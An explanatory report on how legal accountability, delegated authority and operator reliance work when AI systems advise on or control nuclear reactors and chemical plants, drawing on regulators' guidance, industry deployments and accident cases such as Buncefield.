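# Human responsibility and delegated authority when AI advises or controls hazardous facilities

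## How hazardous facilities are controlled and where AI enters

Nuclear reactors, oil refineries and chemical plants are hazardous facilities because a loss of control can spread radiation, fire or toxic gas beyond the site fence. The company that runs such a facility has a legal duty to keep it safe, and a small crew in a control room carries out much of that duty from hour to hour. The crew has long shared the work with automatic equipment, most of it simple enough that an engineer can write down exactly what it will do. Some artificial intelligence (AI) systems now help by finding documents or suggesting a diagnosis, and a few move valves. Whether this weakens the company's accountability (its obligation to answer for an outcome and bear the legal consequences) depends a good deal on where in the plant the AI is used and on what still works when the AI is wrong.

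### One disturbance, from sensor to emergency plan

A distillation column is a tall vessel in which a plant boils a liquid mixture to separate its parts. Steam heats the bottom, and cooling water condenses the vapour at the top. If a pump weakens and the flow of cooling water drops, less vapour condenses and the pressure in the column rises.

A sensor measures the rise and sends the reading to a controller, which compares it with the set point, the pressure the crew wants, and opens the cooling-water valve further. Many such loops use a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which is little more than a formula. If *e* is the gap between reading and set point, the output is Kp·*e* + Ki·∫*e* dt + Kd·d*e*/dt. The three terms depend on the current gap, the gap accumulated over time, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer picks the constants Kp, Ki and Kd. On most days the controller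 corrects the pressure without anyone noticing.

This time the valve is soon wide open and the pressure keeps rising. An alarm goes off when the pressure is above normal but still below the danger point. An operator in the control room has to notice it, work out that cooling is the problem, and cut the steam. Designers do not rely on this too heavily. Under *Control systems*, guidance for chemical sites from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, they typically assume that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action one time in every 10 that it is needed. Exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training might reduce that to one in 100. A large upset makes failure more likely, because it can set off far more alarms than anyone can read.

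If the operator misses the alarm, the pressure reaches the edge of the operating envelope, the ranges of pressure, temperature, flow and other variables within which the company has shown the plant to be safe. The protection system then shuts off the steam, whatever the controller or the operator is doing. This system is separate from normal control and ideally has its own sensor, logic and valve. Engineers call the shutoff a trip, and it normally stays in force until somebody resets it. They also fit interlocks, which block dangerous commands before they take effect. For example, an interlock keeps the steam valve shut while the cooling is off, even if a person or the control system commands it to open. A mechanical relief valve may provide a further backup. If the column still bursts, the only remaining protection is the emergency plan, which covers firefighting, evacuation and warnings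 to the neighbours.

An example shows how much the layers of protection reduce risk. HSE lets designers claim no better than one failure per 100,000 hours for an ordinary control system, or about one in eleven years. Suppose each failure starts an upset and the operator misses one in ten. The plant then needs its automatic shutdown, or trip, about once in 114 years. If the trip is assumed to fail once in 100 demands, an upset gets past every layer about once in 11,000 years. But this calculation works only if the layers fail independently, which is why HSE strongly emphasizes keeping them separate. If the same AI model adjusted the control loop and filtered the alarms, a single situation it failed to recognize could defeat both layers.

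Nuclear plants have the same structure. *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026) describes an inner loop of automatic control, a safety loop that shuts the reactor down, and a wider loop that includes the people in the control room. Bye, who works at the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, does not think the safety loop is ready for AI. The nuclear industry has been wary of using even ordinary digital equipment in that loop. Bye sees more room for AI in the inner loop, if the AI has few inputs and outputs and separate systems cover its failures. In the control room, AI might filter alarms, help with diagnosis or work through procedures.

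Jobs such as planning maintenance and searching reports of past events fall outside all three loops, and engineers doing them usually have time to check an answer. But Bye points out that a tool for searching past events becomes part of the control loop once somebody uses it to advise operators in real time, and then needs the same scrutiny as any other control-room adviser.

### Who does what

The duty holder is the company or licensee that has the legal duty for safety. The operator is a person who monitors and controls the plant from the control room. Some laws, such as the European Union's Seveso III directive on major chemical accidents, instead call the company the operator. The trade press does this too. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* describes the power company Constellation Energy as the operator of 21 reactors. This ambiguity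 confuses discussions of blame, because "the operator is responsible" can refer to either the company or a person in the control room.

The duty holder's operators watch the plant and follow written procedures. A shift supervisor leads the crew, decides what to do when the procedures do not fit, and can have the plant shut down. Site management writes the procedures, staffs the shifts, schedules maintenance and approves changes to equipment, including software. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's guidance *Conduct of Operations at Nuclear Power Plants*, a nuclear plant's operations department normally combines shift workers with staff who keep ordinary hours, and formal documents should set out its structure. The board controls the money and appoints the managers. The regulator, which is outside the company, grants permissions, inspects, and can order a plant to stop, but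 does not run it.

These people make decisions on very different timescales. An operator may have minutes to decide whether to trust the output of an AI system that management chose months or years earlier. By choosing the system, management gives it some delegated authority, meaning the decisions and actions that a duty holder permits a person or system to take, with their limits and conditions.

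### Four roles for AI

The amount of authority given to AI varies widely. The safety consultancy Adelard provides a convenient scale in *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which it wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR).

| Role | What the AI does | What the operator does | Plant example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Finds or presents information and suggests no action | Interprets it and decides | Retrieving a document in answer to a question |
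| Advice | Interprets data or suggests an action | Reviews it, and must accept an action before anything happens | Flagging a pump that will soon need maintenance |
| Limited control | Takes simple actions within a narrow scope | Keeps some oversight and can veto | Setting the flow through one pipe, up to a fixed limit |
| Full autonomy | Plans and carries out sequences of actions across several systems | Has little oversight | A robot that plans its own route while cleaning up a closed site |

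An AI adviser, in the top two rows, cannot move the controls. An autonomous controller, in the bottom two, changes plant settings without an operator approving each change. Adelard acknowledges that one product can do several of these things at once.

How hard it is to check the AI varies from row to row. An operator can often check information against another instrument or document, though omissions are much harder to spot than wrong numbers. Advice is harder to check because the operator has to judge reasons that may not be visible. When the AI has limited control, its outputs are few enough for engineers to list how they might be wrong (a flow too high or too low), even if nobody can predict when they will be. For a fully autonomous system, Adelard doubts that anyone can list all the possible sequences of actions, let alone identify the safe ones. It expects such systems to be used only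 for jobs with no safety significance or where something physical limits the harm, and it advises working out how to assure the first three roles before attempting the fourth.

A wrong summary of an emergency procedure could matter far more than a clumsy valve movement backed up by a good trip system, so the table is not a ranking of danger.

### How a learned model differs from a control program

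A PID controller and a neural network can move the same valve, but they get their behaviour in different ways. Engineers write a conventional control program to meet a specification of what it should do for any input. A learned model acquires its behaviour from examples or, in reinforcement learning, from trial and error guided by a score.

Nobody can write a complete specification for such a model because, as Adelard argues, engineers use machine learning instead of conventional programming when they cannot state the right output for every input. The training data therefore serve as the specification, including any gaps. Years of records from the distillation column might contain thousands of hours of steady running but none with a failing cooling pump. The lack of a specification also makes it harder to tell what counts as a failure. An odd-looking adjustment might be an error, or it might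 be a better way of running the column that no operator had thought of.

A large neural network is also opaque, so an engineer cannot trace a bad output to its cause the way they can trace one from a PID controller to a constant, a wire or a sensor. Testing provides limited assurance because the output can change abruptly between two similar inputs, so good results at both do not guarantee a good result in between.

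Updating an AI model requires much more retesting than updating ordinary code. After fixing a fault in ordinary code, engineers can usually identify which functions the fix might affect and retest those. Retraining a model to correct one error can change what it does on any input, including inputs it used to handle well, and Adelard considers the effect infeasible to predict for all but the simplest models. Leaving a model unchanged can also cause problems, because sensors age and operating conditions shift until the plant's data no longer resembles the training data. A model that keeps learning in service is even harder to justify, and Adelard mostly assumes that plants will freeze the model before using it.

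The contrast between machine learning and conventional software can be exaggerated. Bye notes that engineers can, up to a point, validate a machine-learning model to give the same output for the same input, and so treat it much like other software. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, are different because they can invent plausible falsehoods. Bye contrasts discussion of answers that are correct 94% of the time with nuclear process control, where the failure rates discussed are around one in a million. According to HSE, the international standard IEC 61508 already sets stricter requirements for programmable equipment, including equipment that runs conventional software, than for parts whose behaviour is well defined. With a learned model, a plant mainly loses the chance to gain confidence by inspecting the design, so the case for safety has to rest on the limits, monitors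 and people around the model.

### How far use has gone by late 2026

The most widespread AI in US reactors handles documents. On 18 August 2026, Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, made its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) available to commercial nuclear plants across North America after a six-month pilot. Its partners were the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute. NIVA answers plain-language questions from staff and cites the source records. It also searches reports of past events by meaning, so engineers can find relevant incidents described in different words. World Nuclear News reported that its retrieval models were trained on more than 53 million pages of data from the US nuclear regulator.

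AI take-up at US nuclear plants looks broad. Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), quoting the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, reported in October that nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI during the year and that most had accepted it, though they may not rely on it every day. The magazine also stressed that humans oversee the language models from Atomic Canyon and a rival supplier, Nuclearn, and that the models are kept well away from plant operations.

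That seems right about the controls, but it is already a little generous about operations in general. In July Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose alarms in real time. The company reports that several nuclear plants are using it. Atomic Canyon aimed to begin piloting a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. Nuclear Engineering International describes this as a move from finding documents to diagnosing equipment alongside plant engineers. Neither product controls equipment, but both give advice as well as information, which brings them closer to the control loop than a document search.

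Suppliers now sell AI advisers for the control rooms of power stations and process plants. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes an assistant for its Ovation control system that answers operators' questions and suggests causes for faults in the control equipment, but does not change the control logic. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant went on sale in 2026 after trials at companies including Chevron and TotalEnergies. Express Computer's *Honeywell launches AI-powered Experion Operations Assistant* reports that it predicted alarms 5 to 10 minutes ahead. In the distillation column, that might be long enough to cut the steam before the alarm sounded. The figure would be more useful with a count of missed and false predictions.

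Evonik Oxeno, a German maker of chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses AI to recommend operating conditions at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. The models combine physics with machine learning and draw on more than a million simulations the company ran in advance. Operators review the recommendations before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* reported that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by 6% on average after a dashboard based on the models was introduced in late 2024. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes at the plant may explain part of the saving.

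Evonik Oxeno is also developing an automatic transfer of the results to the plant's control systems. A separate pilot in Singapore, announced in April by Evonik and Imubit (2026), is still "open-loop", meaning that the AI's output goes to people and not to the equipment. Imubit, the AI supplier, presents this as a way to judge the models before considering anything further. This order is sensible. It also means that a model can go from advising people to controlling equipment without being changed, once somebody connects its output to the controls.

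A few sites have made that connection. Yokogawa's learned controllers run acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). The chemical company ENEOS Materials has adopted the same method for a distillation column, according to the German-language report *Erfolgreicher regulärer Einsatz der Yokogawa-KI-Steuerung bei ENEOS Materials*. In September, Patel (2026) reported in *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* that engineers at Purdue University had adjusted a research reactor's power remotely and automatically, a first in the US.

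In June, Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition, a platform that makes recommendations and also takes decisions automatically when the process starts to deviate from normal operation. In the distillation column, it would do the operator's part of the work, which is a bigger step than tuning the underlying control loop. The head of Honeywell's process automation business spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms into production, but so far there had only been a live proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. In November, WAM's *Borouge International accelerates AI, digitalisation deployment* (2026) still described it as a completed proof of concept on the way to a full-scale AI control room.

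Honeywell also promotes the platform as a way for less experienced operators to run a plant with a veteran's knowledge, but Adelard worries that less skilled staff may not know enough to notice when the AI is wrong. If so, the plants with the most to gain from these systems are also the least able to catch their mistakes. Nearly all the performance figures come from companies that sell or have bought the technology, so they can't settle this question and are better evidence of what plants have installed than of how well it works.

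Any duty holder that installs such a system has to answer three questions. The first, accountability, is whether the duty holder remains fully responsible for the plant's safety when an AI gave the advice or moved the valve, and what responsibility that leaves the individual operator. The second, delegation, is what the AI may do, how to write down its limits, and what equipment will enforce them when the AI fails. The third, reliance, is how operators behave when the AI's advice is usually right or when they rarely have to intervene in its control, and whether they can still step in when needed.

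## What the duty holder cannot hand over

Duty holders routinely hand over work to contractors who inspect welds, software firms that maintain control systems, and PID controllers that set valves. The legal duty for safety stays with the company whoever or whatever does the work, which is why lawyers call it non-delegable. This rule is older than AI, and under it a duty holder still answers for the plant when a model gave the advice or moved the valve. It is less clear what the company must know about the model to carry out that duty.

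### Where the rule comes from

The broadest statement for nuclear plants is the first of the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006), which places the prime responsibility for safety on the person or organisation responsible for the facility. If there is a licence, the licensee keeps that responsibility for the facility's whole life, and the IAEA says it "cannot be delegated". Designers, manufacturers and contractors have responsibilities of their own, but these do not reduce the licensee's. The licensee must also train people, set procedures, and check that the design and equipment are good enough.

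The IAEA's principles do not bind companies directly, but a treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, gives the rule legal force between states. Article 9 requires each state to ensure that the licence holder bears prime responsibility and meets it (Centre for International Law, *1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety*, 1994). The convention covers only land-based civil nuclear power plants, and each country must implement it through its own law.

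In Britain the main law is the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which applies to refineries and chemical plants as well as reactors. Section 2 requires a company to protect its employees, and section 3 requires it to protect everyone else its business might harm. Both duties apply "so far as is reasonably practicable". The courts have long taken this to mean that a company must take a precaution unless the cost, time and trouble would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. Elliott and Appleby's *Legislation and proportionality reckoning with risk* points out that breaking these duties is a crime. A company can arrange by contract who pays for an accident, but it cannot pass on its criminal liability that way.

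Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* then reverses the usual burden of proof. Once the prosecution shows that the company exposed people to a risk, the company must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. A lawyer writing in the trade magazine SHP (2023) describes section 40 as the starting point when clients ask whether they have done enough. In 1975 a minister defended the clause in Parliament by arguing that defendants would already have considered what precautions were practicable (Hansard, *Health and safety breaches proof*). A company that installed a model without working out how it might go wrong would have no such assessment to show the court.

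Sites with large quantities of dangerous substances also come under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH), which put most of the EU's Seveso III directive into British law. Companies must take "all measures necessary" to prevent major accidents and limit the consequences. HSE's *Background for operators* explains that, because nobody can remove every risk, regulators apply this proportionately and expect companies to reduce risks to people to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Sites with greater hazards must meet a higher standard. The larger sites must also keep a safety report and review it whenever a change to the plant or how it runs might affect the risk. Connecting an AI's output to the controls could easily be such a change, even if no pipe or valve is new.

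### Knowledge and consent at a reactor's controls

US law is more specific about who may operate the equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has long made it a condition of reactor licences that the licensee let only licensed operators manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions such as supervised trainees (Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.54(i)). "Controls" means equipment that directly affects the reactor's power or its reactivity (how far the chain reaction is from holding steady), such as the mechanism that moves the control rods.

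Under paragraph (j), people may operate other equipment that can affect power only with the "knowledge and consent" of a licensed operator at the controls. For example, opening the turbine's steam valves in a pressurised water reactor draws off heat faster, which cools the water returning to the core and raises the power. Paragraph (k) requires a licensed operator to be at the controls whenever the reactor is operating. Paragraph (m) sets minimum crews for power reactors and requires a senior operator in the control room while the reactor is running, though the US has drawn up different staffing rules for new designs.

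These rules are about people, but automatic equipment has moved control rods for decades. In many pressurised water reactors, a control system moves the rods to hold the coolant at a set temperature. Switching this system to automatic amounts to standing consent for a range of future movements, which the operator can withdraw at any time by switching it back. The operator also has the knowledge, because a fixed rule links temperature to rod movement and an experienced person can tell when a movement looks wrong.

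An operator could give standing consent to a learned controller just as easily, but would know much less about what they were consenting to. Asking the operator to approve every movement would solve this, but it would turn the controller into an adviser. The regulation requires the knowledge and consent of a licensed operator who is present, so a company would struggle to argue that its engineers consented for everyone when they approved the software.

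The most defensible reading is probably in between. The operator would have to know how far and how fast the software can move the equipment, and in which plant conditions, and be able to see what it is doing and stop it. Software updates are still a problem, because if engineers retrain the model overnight, the morning shift's consent may be based on experience with the previous version.

Regulators have recognised this difficulty but have not resolved it. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the NRC, states that when a machine makes decisions, a human "may or may not be responsible" for its behaviour, and that this could profoundly affect the licensing of reactor operators. The uncertainty is about the individual in the control room, whose share of the blame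 is a separate question, and it does not relieve the company of responsibility.

### Two accidents involving contractors

In 1990 a contractor's employee was repairing the lining of a tank at Associated Octel's chlorine plant in Ellesmere Port, in north-west England. He was inside the tank, working by the light of an electric bulb, with a bucket of acetone, a highly flammable solvent. The bulb broke, the vapour caught fire, and he was badly burned. The prosecution charged Octel under section 3. Octel argued that the repair was the contractor's business, because an independent contractor decides how to do its own work.

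The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, upheld Octel's conviction in 1996. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that maintaining the plant was part of Octel's own undertaking, so Octel itself had a duty to ensure it was done safely, as far as was reasonably practicable. Octel's control over the work was relevant to deciding what was reasonably practicable. A company that hires a specialist for skills it lacks may sometimes be able to do little more than rely on the specialist. In other cases it can reasonably set conditions, and Octel already had a permit system through which it could have insisted on a safer lamp and a closed container.

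The same reasoning would apply to a bought-in model that adjusts a distillation column. Running the column is plainly part of the company's undertaking, so the company could not escape the duty by saying that only the vendor understood the model. It could argue that relying on the vendor was all it could reasonably do, and that argument might work for an obscure flaw in the training data that even a capable buyer might miss. The argument would be very weak if the company had not limited how far the model could move the valve, because such a limit is cheap and requires no knowledge of neural networks.

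Buncefield is a harder case because the contractors were supplying the safeguards. On 11 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield oil depot, north of London, was filling with petrol from a pipeline. At about three in the morning its level gauge stuck, so the control room display showed a steady level while the petrol kept rising. The supervisors relied on alarms to tell them when a tank was nearly full, but the same gauge drove those alarms, so none sounded.

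An independent high-level switch should still have stopped the flow. Its test lever needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The contractor who installed the switch did not fit the padlock because he thought it was there to prevent tampering, and the supplier had not made its purpose clear. Without the padlock, the switch did not work. The tank overflowed for some time, and shortly after six o'clock the vapour exploded. More than 40 people were injured and nobody died.

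Investigators found that the gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Staff had sometimes freed it themselves and sometimes called the maintenance contractor, but nobody had found the cause. By December the gauge was known to be unreliable, and the company was still using it to fill tanks.

Courts convicted five companies in 2010. The judge fined Total UK, whose staff ran the site, £3.6 million; Hertfordshire Oil Storage, the joint venture of Total and Chevron legally in charge of it, £1.45 million; and the British Pipeline Agency £300,000. Motherwell Control Systems, which had installed the switch, and TAV Engineering, which had supplied it, were fined £1,000 each. The suppliers' guilt did not reduce the site companies' liability, and their small fines show that a duty holder should not rely much on the law to discipline a small vendor.

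ONR's guide for nuclear inspectors, *Licensee Core Safety and Intelligent Customer Capabilities* (2024), lists Buncefield among events that decisions about contractors directly contributed to. The site needed its supplier to explain what a padlock was for, which would have taken a sentence or two. An AI vendor may have much more to explain and more reason to keep it private.

### What a buyer needs from an AI vendor

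ONR examined this problem between September 2025 and March 2026 in a regulatory sandbox, an exercise in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone applies to use it. Its partners included Sellafield, which manages much of Britain's nuclear waste, and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station. They studied AI that checks X-ray images of welds for defects and AI that helps sort and measure radioactive waste.

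ONR's summary report *Regulatory sandboxing* (April 2026) found no fundamental reason why the two AI uses it examined would be incompatible with existing regulation. It accepts that a dutyholder may pass some governance work to suppliers but states that the dutyholder remains legally accountable. The report is not a formal regulatory position, and neither use was in a control room, but its statement on accountability only applies an existing ONR rule.

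The same goes for ONR's demand that dutyholders act as an "intelligent customer". Its guide for inspectors uses this term for a company that can tell when it needs outside work, specify that work, set standards for it, supervise it, and judge whether to accept the result. For AI, the company must also understand how the system fails and whether it suits the site. ONR says the necessary skills are currently limited within the nuclear sector.

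Discussions in the sandbox centred on three claims that a company would have to support with evidence: what the system must do is defined well enough, the system does it at the start, and it will keep doing it. The duty holder can supply most of the evidence for the first claim because it knows the plant. For the second, it needs to know what data the vendor trained the model on and how the model performed in tests, including which cases it got wrong. For the third, it needs advance warning and a record of every change the vendor makes.

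Vendors may refuse to supply some of this evidence. ONR warns that intellectual property issues may arise when dutyholders press suppliers of models or training data for it. This is more a forecast than a finding, because the companies were developing the weld and waste-measuring systems themselves. It is still believable, because the training data and the list of known failures are valuable to a competitor and are also what a safety engineer most needs to see.

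The company should settle this before signing, as ONR recommends, while it can still walk away. The contract might let the company's engineers, or an independent assessor bound to secrecy, examine the evidence without publishing it. It might also forbid updates without notice and guarantee access to the approved version for a fixed period. If the vendor still refuses, the company can test the model on its own plant data and put it behind limits that hold whatever the model does. If neither gives enough confidence for a job, the company should not use the model for it, because the vendor's refusal explains the missing evidence but does not make the plant safer.

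Vendors have legal duties too. Section 6 of the 1974 Act applies to anyone who designs, makes or supplies an article for use at work. That clearly covers a high-level switch, but it is less clear whether it covers a model sold as an online service with no physical product.

Financial liability for nuclear accidents falls even more heavily on the plant's operator. Under the Paris and Vienna conventions, victims claim against the operator, regardless of whose equipment failed. Unless the damage was deliberate, the operator can recover the money from a supplier only if their contract expressly allows it. These rules make claims simpler for victims, but they also mean that an AI vendor may have little money at stake in a reactor accident unless the operator negotiates a right to recover from it.

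### If the regulator can see the same data

An AI that monitors a plant continuously could send its results to the regulator as well as the control room. This possibility came up in International RegLab, a project run by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) that resembles ONR's sandbox. The NEA's *AI in nuclear operations* reports that about 30 regulators, licensees, vendors and technologists met in Toronto in October 2025 and considered an AI that detects anomalies in a nuclear plant's live data.

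According to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026), participants thought that access to real-time data would benefit regulators as well as plants. But they saw a potential problem if this access shifted legal responsibility or changed what people expected of regulators. The NEA's own summary, *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, does not mention this concern. It concentrates on data quality and on whether an AI can explain its outputs. Participants thought that such explanations were not enough by themselves for uses with high safety implications.

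The IAEA gives regulators important responsibilities but repeats that the prime responsibility rests with the licensee. Formally, a regulator who watches an anomaly develop does not take on the licensee's responsibility. The danger lies more in how people behave. A plant manager who knows that the regulator sees the same screen might take the regulator's silence as approval, and the regulator might assume that the control room is dealing with the problem. After an accident, lawyers would certainly want to know who had seen the warning.

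A regulator could avoid much of this by receiving the data after a delay, or by agreeing in writing that its access does not imply approval. The issue may soon become more pressing because the project's next exercise concerns remote operations, according to NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop* (2026).

### When the law might count against AI, or against refusing it

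Because the duty holder has to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, it has to compare the plant with the AI to the plant with the best practical alternative. Either could be better, depending on the job.

The main argument against AI, given by CNSC, ONR and NRC, is that engineering standards favour the simplest technology that will do the job, because people can analyse how it fails. If a plain pressure switch gives the same protection as a neural network, choosing the network adds unknown failures for no safety benefit. Their example in favour of AI is a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle radioactive material through built-in gloves. If AI can do the handling, workers receive less radiation, and the risk of the AI damaging the container may be negligible by comparison.

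In many cases, it is less obvious which option is safer. One of the systems in ONR's sandbox would use a camera to pick out certain items of waste, a job that people now do by eye. The manual process, combined with radiation checks, sends no items to the wrong category. The AI detects about 80% of what it should, although a separate detector without AI would check the items it picks. The manual process sorts much more accurately, but it is slow and may expose workers to radiation, and the delay can leave old waste in ageing buildings for longer. ONR therefore tells companies to compare risks over the whole life of a system. The AI might be safer on that basis, provided the other checks catch its mistakes.

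A small difference in how many upsets an AI catches can determine whether control-room operators miss fewer or more of them than they would without it. Suppose that operators working alone miss one upset in ten. With an AI installed to warn them, they miss only one in 50 when it gives a warning, but half when it stays silent, because they have come to wait for it. If the AI catches 90% of upsets, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.068, or about one in 15, which is better than before. If it catches 80%, the rate is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.116, or about one in nine, which is worse than having no AI, and the break-even point is about 83%.

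These figures are invented, but a duty holder would need real ones. It would also have to estimate how its own operators behave when the AI misses something, which no vendor can determine from a test set.

A company could in principle break the law by refusing to use AI. For example, similar plants might have used a cheap monitoring system for years that reliably caught leaks earlier. If a company had rejected that system and then had a leak, section 40 would require it to prove that installing the system was not reasonably practicable. General distrust of AI would be a poor defence. ONR expects that some new techniques may in time become recognised good practice, and an expectation that companies use AI would probably arise in this way.

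That time has not come for AI in control rooms. ONR notes that AI has had only limited operational use at nuclear installations, particularly in support of safety-related functions, and that there is little real-world data for comparing it with the alternatives. For now, a company that seriously considers an AI adviser and rejects it is in a much safer legal position than one that installs it without serious consideration.

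How regulators apply the test may also change. In November 2025 a British government taskforce called for clearer rules on which nuclear risks are tolerable and what counts as a proportionate precaution (Browne Jacobson, *Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce report*, 2025). The government accepted the recommendations in March 2026 and, according to New Energy World's *Full speed ahead on fission and fusion* (2026), plans to carry them out by 2027.

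### Accountability without knowledge

All of this assumes that the duty holder can make these judgements. The most serious objection to the non-delegable duty is that a company can stay accountable on paper while losing the knowledge it needs to keep the plant safe. This can happen when it buys a model that its engineers cannot inspect, its operators get out of practice, and the people who remember the old way of running the plant retire. After an accident, a court could still easily find someone to convict, and courts did identify the companies responsible for the explosion at the Buncefield depot. But the duty exists to prevent accidents, and a fine cannot restore knowledge that the company lost years earlier.

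Regulators treat keeping the knowledge as part of the duty. ONR expects a nuclear licensee to be the "controlling mind" of its site, able to make and carry out its own safety decisions. Several conditions of the nuclear site licence support this. Condition 12 requires suitably qualified people for any work that may affect safety, condition 26 puts such operations under the control of qualified supervisors appointed by the licensee, and condition 36 requires the licensee to keep enough staff and money and to control changes to its organisation. A licensee that relies on one specialist contractor for essential safety work must justify the choice and explain what it would do if the contract ended. An inspector can therefore object to the loss of knowledge before anything goes wrong.

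If a contractor writes a safety analysis, the licensee still has to know whether the method and data are appropriate, understand the limits of the result, and be able to challenge it. ONR does not expect the licensee to be able to do the detailed work itself. By that standard, the operator of a refinery or a reactor could use a neural network without employing people who could build one.

This answer works well for ordinary contractors but is less complete for AI. An engineer can challenge a conventional analysis by following the steps that led to its result. With a large neural network, even the vendor's staff may be unable to explain the result, so the company has to challenge the model by testing how it behaves. The company can run the model on upsets from its own records that the vendor has never seen, fail a sensor on purpose, and decide in advance which results would make it switch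 the model off. This takes people who know the plant very well, and they are harder to hire than people who know AI.

A useful check would be to imagine that the company could not reach the vendor for a week. The company should still be able to say whether the model was working properly, who could switch it off, and how the plant would run without it. If it needs the vendor to answer these questions, it is not an intelligent customer. The check would be just as useful at a chemical plant, which has no nuclear site licence and where the case for keeping staff who can answer these questions rests on more general duties.

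Keeping those people may be the hardest part, as the weld-inspection proposal in ONR's sandbox shows. At present a radiographer examines the images. Under the proposal, the AI would screen them first, and the radiographer would examine every image with a significant defect but only a sample of those the AI had cleared. The estimated benefit is about £20 million for a typical new power station. Yet the company would still need skilled radiographers to label the training images, check the next version of the model, and find the defects it missed. They learned that skill by examining the images that the AI would now clear. ONR asks companies to consider this loss of skill in the short and long term. A company could slow it by having radiographers examine a share of the images before they see the AI's results, but this would reduce the saving.

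## How to specify the authority given to an AI

A company cannot hand over its duty to keep a plant safe, but it can delegate authority to an AI to make some of the decisions. That authority needs limits and conditions. An instruction such as "the AI manages the tank pressure" has neither, because it does not specify whether the AI may stop a pump, how long the AI may run unattended, or who may switch it off.

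Authority is easy to confuse with ability, control and responsibility. Ability means having the skill, information and time to do a job. Control means influencing what happens. Responsibility for a task means the task is yours to do, while responsibility for an outcome means people can fairly praise or blame you for it. An operator on a tea break has the authority and the ability to adjust a valve but is not controlling it. If an engineer connects a model to a valve that nobody cleared it to move, the model has control without authority.

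Work on automated cars has produced a rule for keeping ability, authority and responsibility consistent. Nobody should have more authority than ability, or more responsibility than their authority and ability can support. Ability includes being able to act in time, so an operator who needs ten minutes to diagnose a fault cannot deal with one that does its damage in two. The worst mismatch is when a machine does the whole job but a person keeps all the responsibility for it.

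The authority to control something also differs from the authority to change who controls it. A company might let an AI set a valve but not let it switch itself on. Many engineers hold that a human must always have the final say over automation. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, argue that whether a human should have it depends on the context. Process plants have long made an exception for trips (automatic shutdowns), which operators cannot veto.

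### The double bind

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), described a hypothetical computer consultant that collects data from its user, works out a solution and presents it. The user has formal authority to accept or reject the solution but has little part in reaching it. Woods expected that, in practice, some users would always reject the machine's answer, finding grounds to call it unreliable, while others would never overrule it because the consequences of being wrong were too serious.

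Woods used the term "responsibility/authority double bind" for a situation in which a person is responsible for the outcome but has lost any real power to decide it. People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid this by handing over both the authority and the responsibility.

*Behind Human Error* lists three ways in which people can look wrong in hindsight after a machine advises them. They can reject advice that was right, follow advice that was wrong, or rightly distrust the advice but fail to fix the problem themselves. All three remain possible even if the machine's output is called "only advice".

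After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, managers at one nuclear plant demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures that were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Staff would be wrong whether they followed a bad procedure or broke it. According to a 1993 study by Hirschhorn, summarised in *Behind Human Error*, they coped by secretly working around the rules, which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". A strict order to follow an AI adviser would probably have the same effect.

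Woods's remedy was to use the computer to help people reach a decision instead of giving them a finished one. For example, an AI advising on a storage tank could show how the pressure would change at several valve settings. This works when the operator has time to think. In a fast upset, a single recommended action is more useful. It would then be fairer for the company to tell operators in advance to follow the advice within certain limits, and to accept that operators who do so have acted correctly.

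### What a level of automation leaves out

The traditional way to describe a machine's authority is to give it a number. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, were writing about remotely controlled underwater vehicles when they proposed a scale of ten levels. In its commonly quoted form the scale runs as follows:

1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
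3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always tells the person.
8. It acts, and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts, and tells the person only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and ignores the person.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) added a second dimension by dividing the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. With an AI adviser, the first two stages might be highly automated and the third partly automated, while a person does all of the fourth.

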